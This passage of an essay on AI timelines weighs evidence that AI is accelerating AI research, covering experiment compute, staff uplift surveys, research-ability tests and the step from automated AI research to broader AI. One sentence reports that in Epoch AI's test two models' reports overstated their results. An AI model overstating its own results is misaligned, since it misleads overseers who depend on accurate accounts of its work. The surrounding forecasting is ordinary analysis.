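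Davidson thinks r could still be above or below 1 and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Tadepalli's objection about experiments

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but later changed his mind. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli 2026) argues that faster growth in the compute used for experiments could have caused much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but did not publicly rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He thinks a company whose researchers had become much more productive would be foolish not to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling that compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times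 as fast, even with no change in labour.

This makes a large difference to Cotra's calculation. The table uses her assumptions, including that half of progress comes from software, but leaves out her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Labour uplift if compute for experiments stays on trend | Labour uplift if that compute rises by the same factor |
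|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x | 2.4x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 3x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 5x |

If Anthropic increased compute for experiments as fast as AI increased labour, a threefold rise in each would explain a doubling of progress. A labour uplift of 3 is close to Kwa's estimate from the code data and much easier to believe than 9.

Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration. With Greenblatt's exponents, labour contributes 55% of the acceleration that labour and compute cause together. If other factors cause a fifth of the total, labour's share is 44%, and the speed-up due to AI is a factor of about 1.36 instead of 1.7. Greenblatt had forecast a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for this year, so even the lower estimate would be somewhat above his range.

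METR's team guessed 80% even after seeing internal data on compute that Tadepalli has not seen. This is some evidence against him, but outsiders cannot check it while the data remain redacted. His own explanation provides a better reply, because it begins with AI. If Anthropic gave researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, then AI indirectly caused that increase, and the feedback loop is still working.

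The two causes would affect the future differently, however. AI can keep adding labour as models improve, but a lab can raise compute for experiments above trend only temporarily, by taking chips from training runs and customers or by buying more than it planned. If compute caused about half of the acceleration, that half may soon stop growing. Davidson's update on the second stage would also have less support, because he assumed that only labour had grown faster than before.

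Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that staff report. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, to losing its best models. He suspects the company's researchers would reject both trades. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a labour uplift of about 1.3.

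That figure underestimates the full effect of AI because it measures only the gain from models newer than GPT-5.2, which was already helping with research. It also measures that gain at a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher. Still, the question is better than asking for a speedup multiple, because it makes people think about what they would lose.

Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up on benchmarks in the autumn with its Gemini 4 models, although its internal models had seemed weaker than those at Anthropic and OpenAI. If AI help were already the main source of progress, the labs with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. The argument is suggestive, but catching up is easier than leading, and DeepMind has a lot of compute and its own AI to help with research. Tadepalli also accepts that a gap between the labs'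 internal models may remain.

### Tests of research ability

METR measured how fast a company full of expert researchers was improving its models. Such a company could speed up a lot while people still supplied all the important ideas, but a SAR would have to come up with those ideas itself. Three studies from 2026 tested more directly whether AI can do that.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. Each model's experiments cost thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already seen the method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

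In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. Coding was no longer the obstacle, since the agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) suggests the opposite. It compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt by any of 24 experts on each of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts, and AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, AI would have matched the best human attempts around June 2026.

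These results are compatible, because choosing good experiments on a given problem is only one part of research taste. Epoch AI's task required a new idea that worked, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on the judgement of people who knew the problem well. The models also differ, and a few months of progress matter a lot when efficiency doubles every three months. The Opus 5.5 result is therefore better evidence of how well current AI can direct experiments, while the failures are better evidence of how well it can come up with new ideas.

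If most of a lab's progress comes from trying many modest changes and keeping the ones that help, an AI that uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts is very valuable, even if it invents little. If progress depends on rare ideas like the transformer, the Epoch AI test is more relevant, but it has covered only one such method. Testing newer models on several human discoveries they had not seen would give much better evidence. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure", so these tests may not stay useful for long.

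### The step from SAR to TED-AI

Tadepalli's remaining objection is that automating AI research is different from building AI that can do every expert's job. People with long timelines often accept that AI will become very good at AI research, but expect progress elsewhere to be held up by a lack of data, such as records of how people do other jobs. METR assessed only the automation of AI research, so nothing it found at Anthropic counts against that view.

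The AI Futures Project treats TED-AI as a further milestone that faster research will reach. In support of this view, a SAR could look for methods that learn from less data, and it could build training tasks for other fields much faster than people do. Kokotajlo makes the same kind of argument about continual learning. But some data take time to collect, however clever the researcher is. An AI can't find out which management decisions have good results after a year without waiting a year, unless somebody has already kept suitable records.

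The length of the step depends on how much of it AI can speed up. If it would take N years at the present pace, AI can't speed up a share f of the work, and the rest goes s times as fast, the wait is

N × (f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose N is six years and a SAR arrives at the end of 2027.

| Share AI can't speed up | Wait if the rest goes 3x as fast | Wait if the rest goes 10x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 7 months |
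| 25% | 3 years | 2 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 3.3 years |
| 75% | 5 years | 4.7 years |

If AI can speed up all of the work, raising s from 3 to 10 brings TED-AI forward by 17 months. If AI can't speed up half of the work, the same change brings it forward by only about eight months. In that case, TED-AI would still be more than three years away, in 2031, even with an intelligence explosion in AI research.

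A 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 therefore requires TED-AI to follow the SAR very quickly, since the forecasters expect the SAR to arrive only in 2027. Tadepalli finds it plausible that hard-to-check work will be a bottleneck but says he hasn't studied the question enough to take a firm position. The forecast for SAR has much better support than the forecast for TED-AI.

### What the fifth belief replaces

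The strong form of the bitter lesson matters less if AI speeds up AI research, because current methods could then help find whatever they lack for AGI. In the earlier waiting-time example, research at five times today's pace made AGI within four years much more likely, even with three ideas missing. The example assumes that AI speeds up the search for major ideas as much as it speeds up ordinary improvements. Benson-Tilsen denies this, and Epoch AI's test gives some reason to doubt it.

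Whether prediction amounts to understanding also matters less, at least until AI has automated its own research. A model that knows little about medicine or law could still test changes to a training method, because a computer can measure the results. The question matters more again at the step to TED-AI, when the model's skills have to carry over to other work.

The fifth belief still depends on trends continuing, though a forecast of SAR in 2027 depends on this for only about another year. More labour can't fully replace experiments, so a fall in the compute available for research would slow the loop. The forecast also extrapolates from an acceleration that METR has observed at one company for about a year.

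Benchmark validity remains the most important of the four. Apart from the evidence Anthropic redacted, METR's estimate relies mainly on AECI, which tracks tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. If its newer models score higher partly because they were tuned more closely to those tests, both the acceleration and the labour uplift that Cotra infers from it are smaller than they appear.
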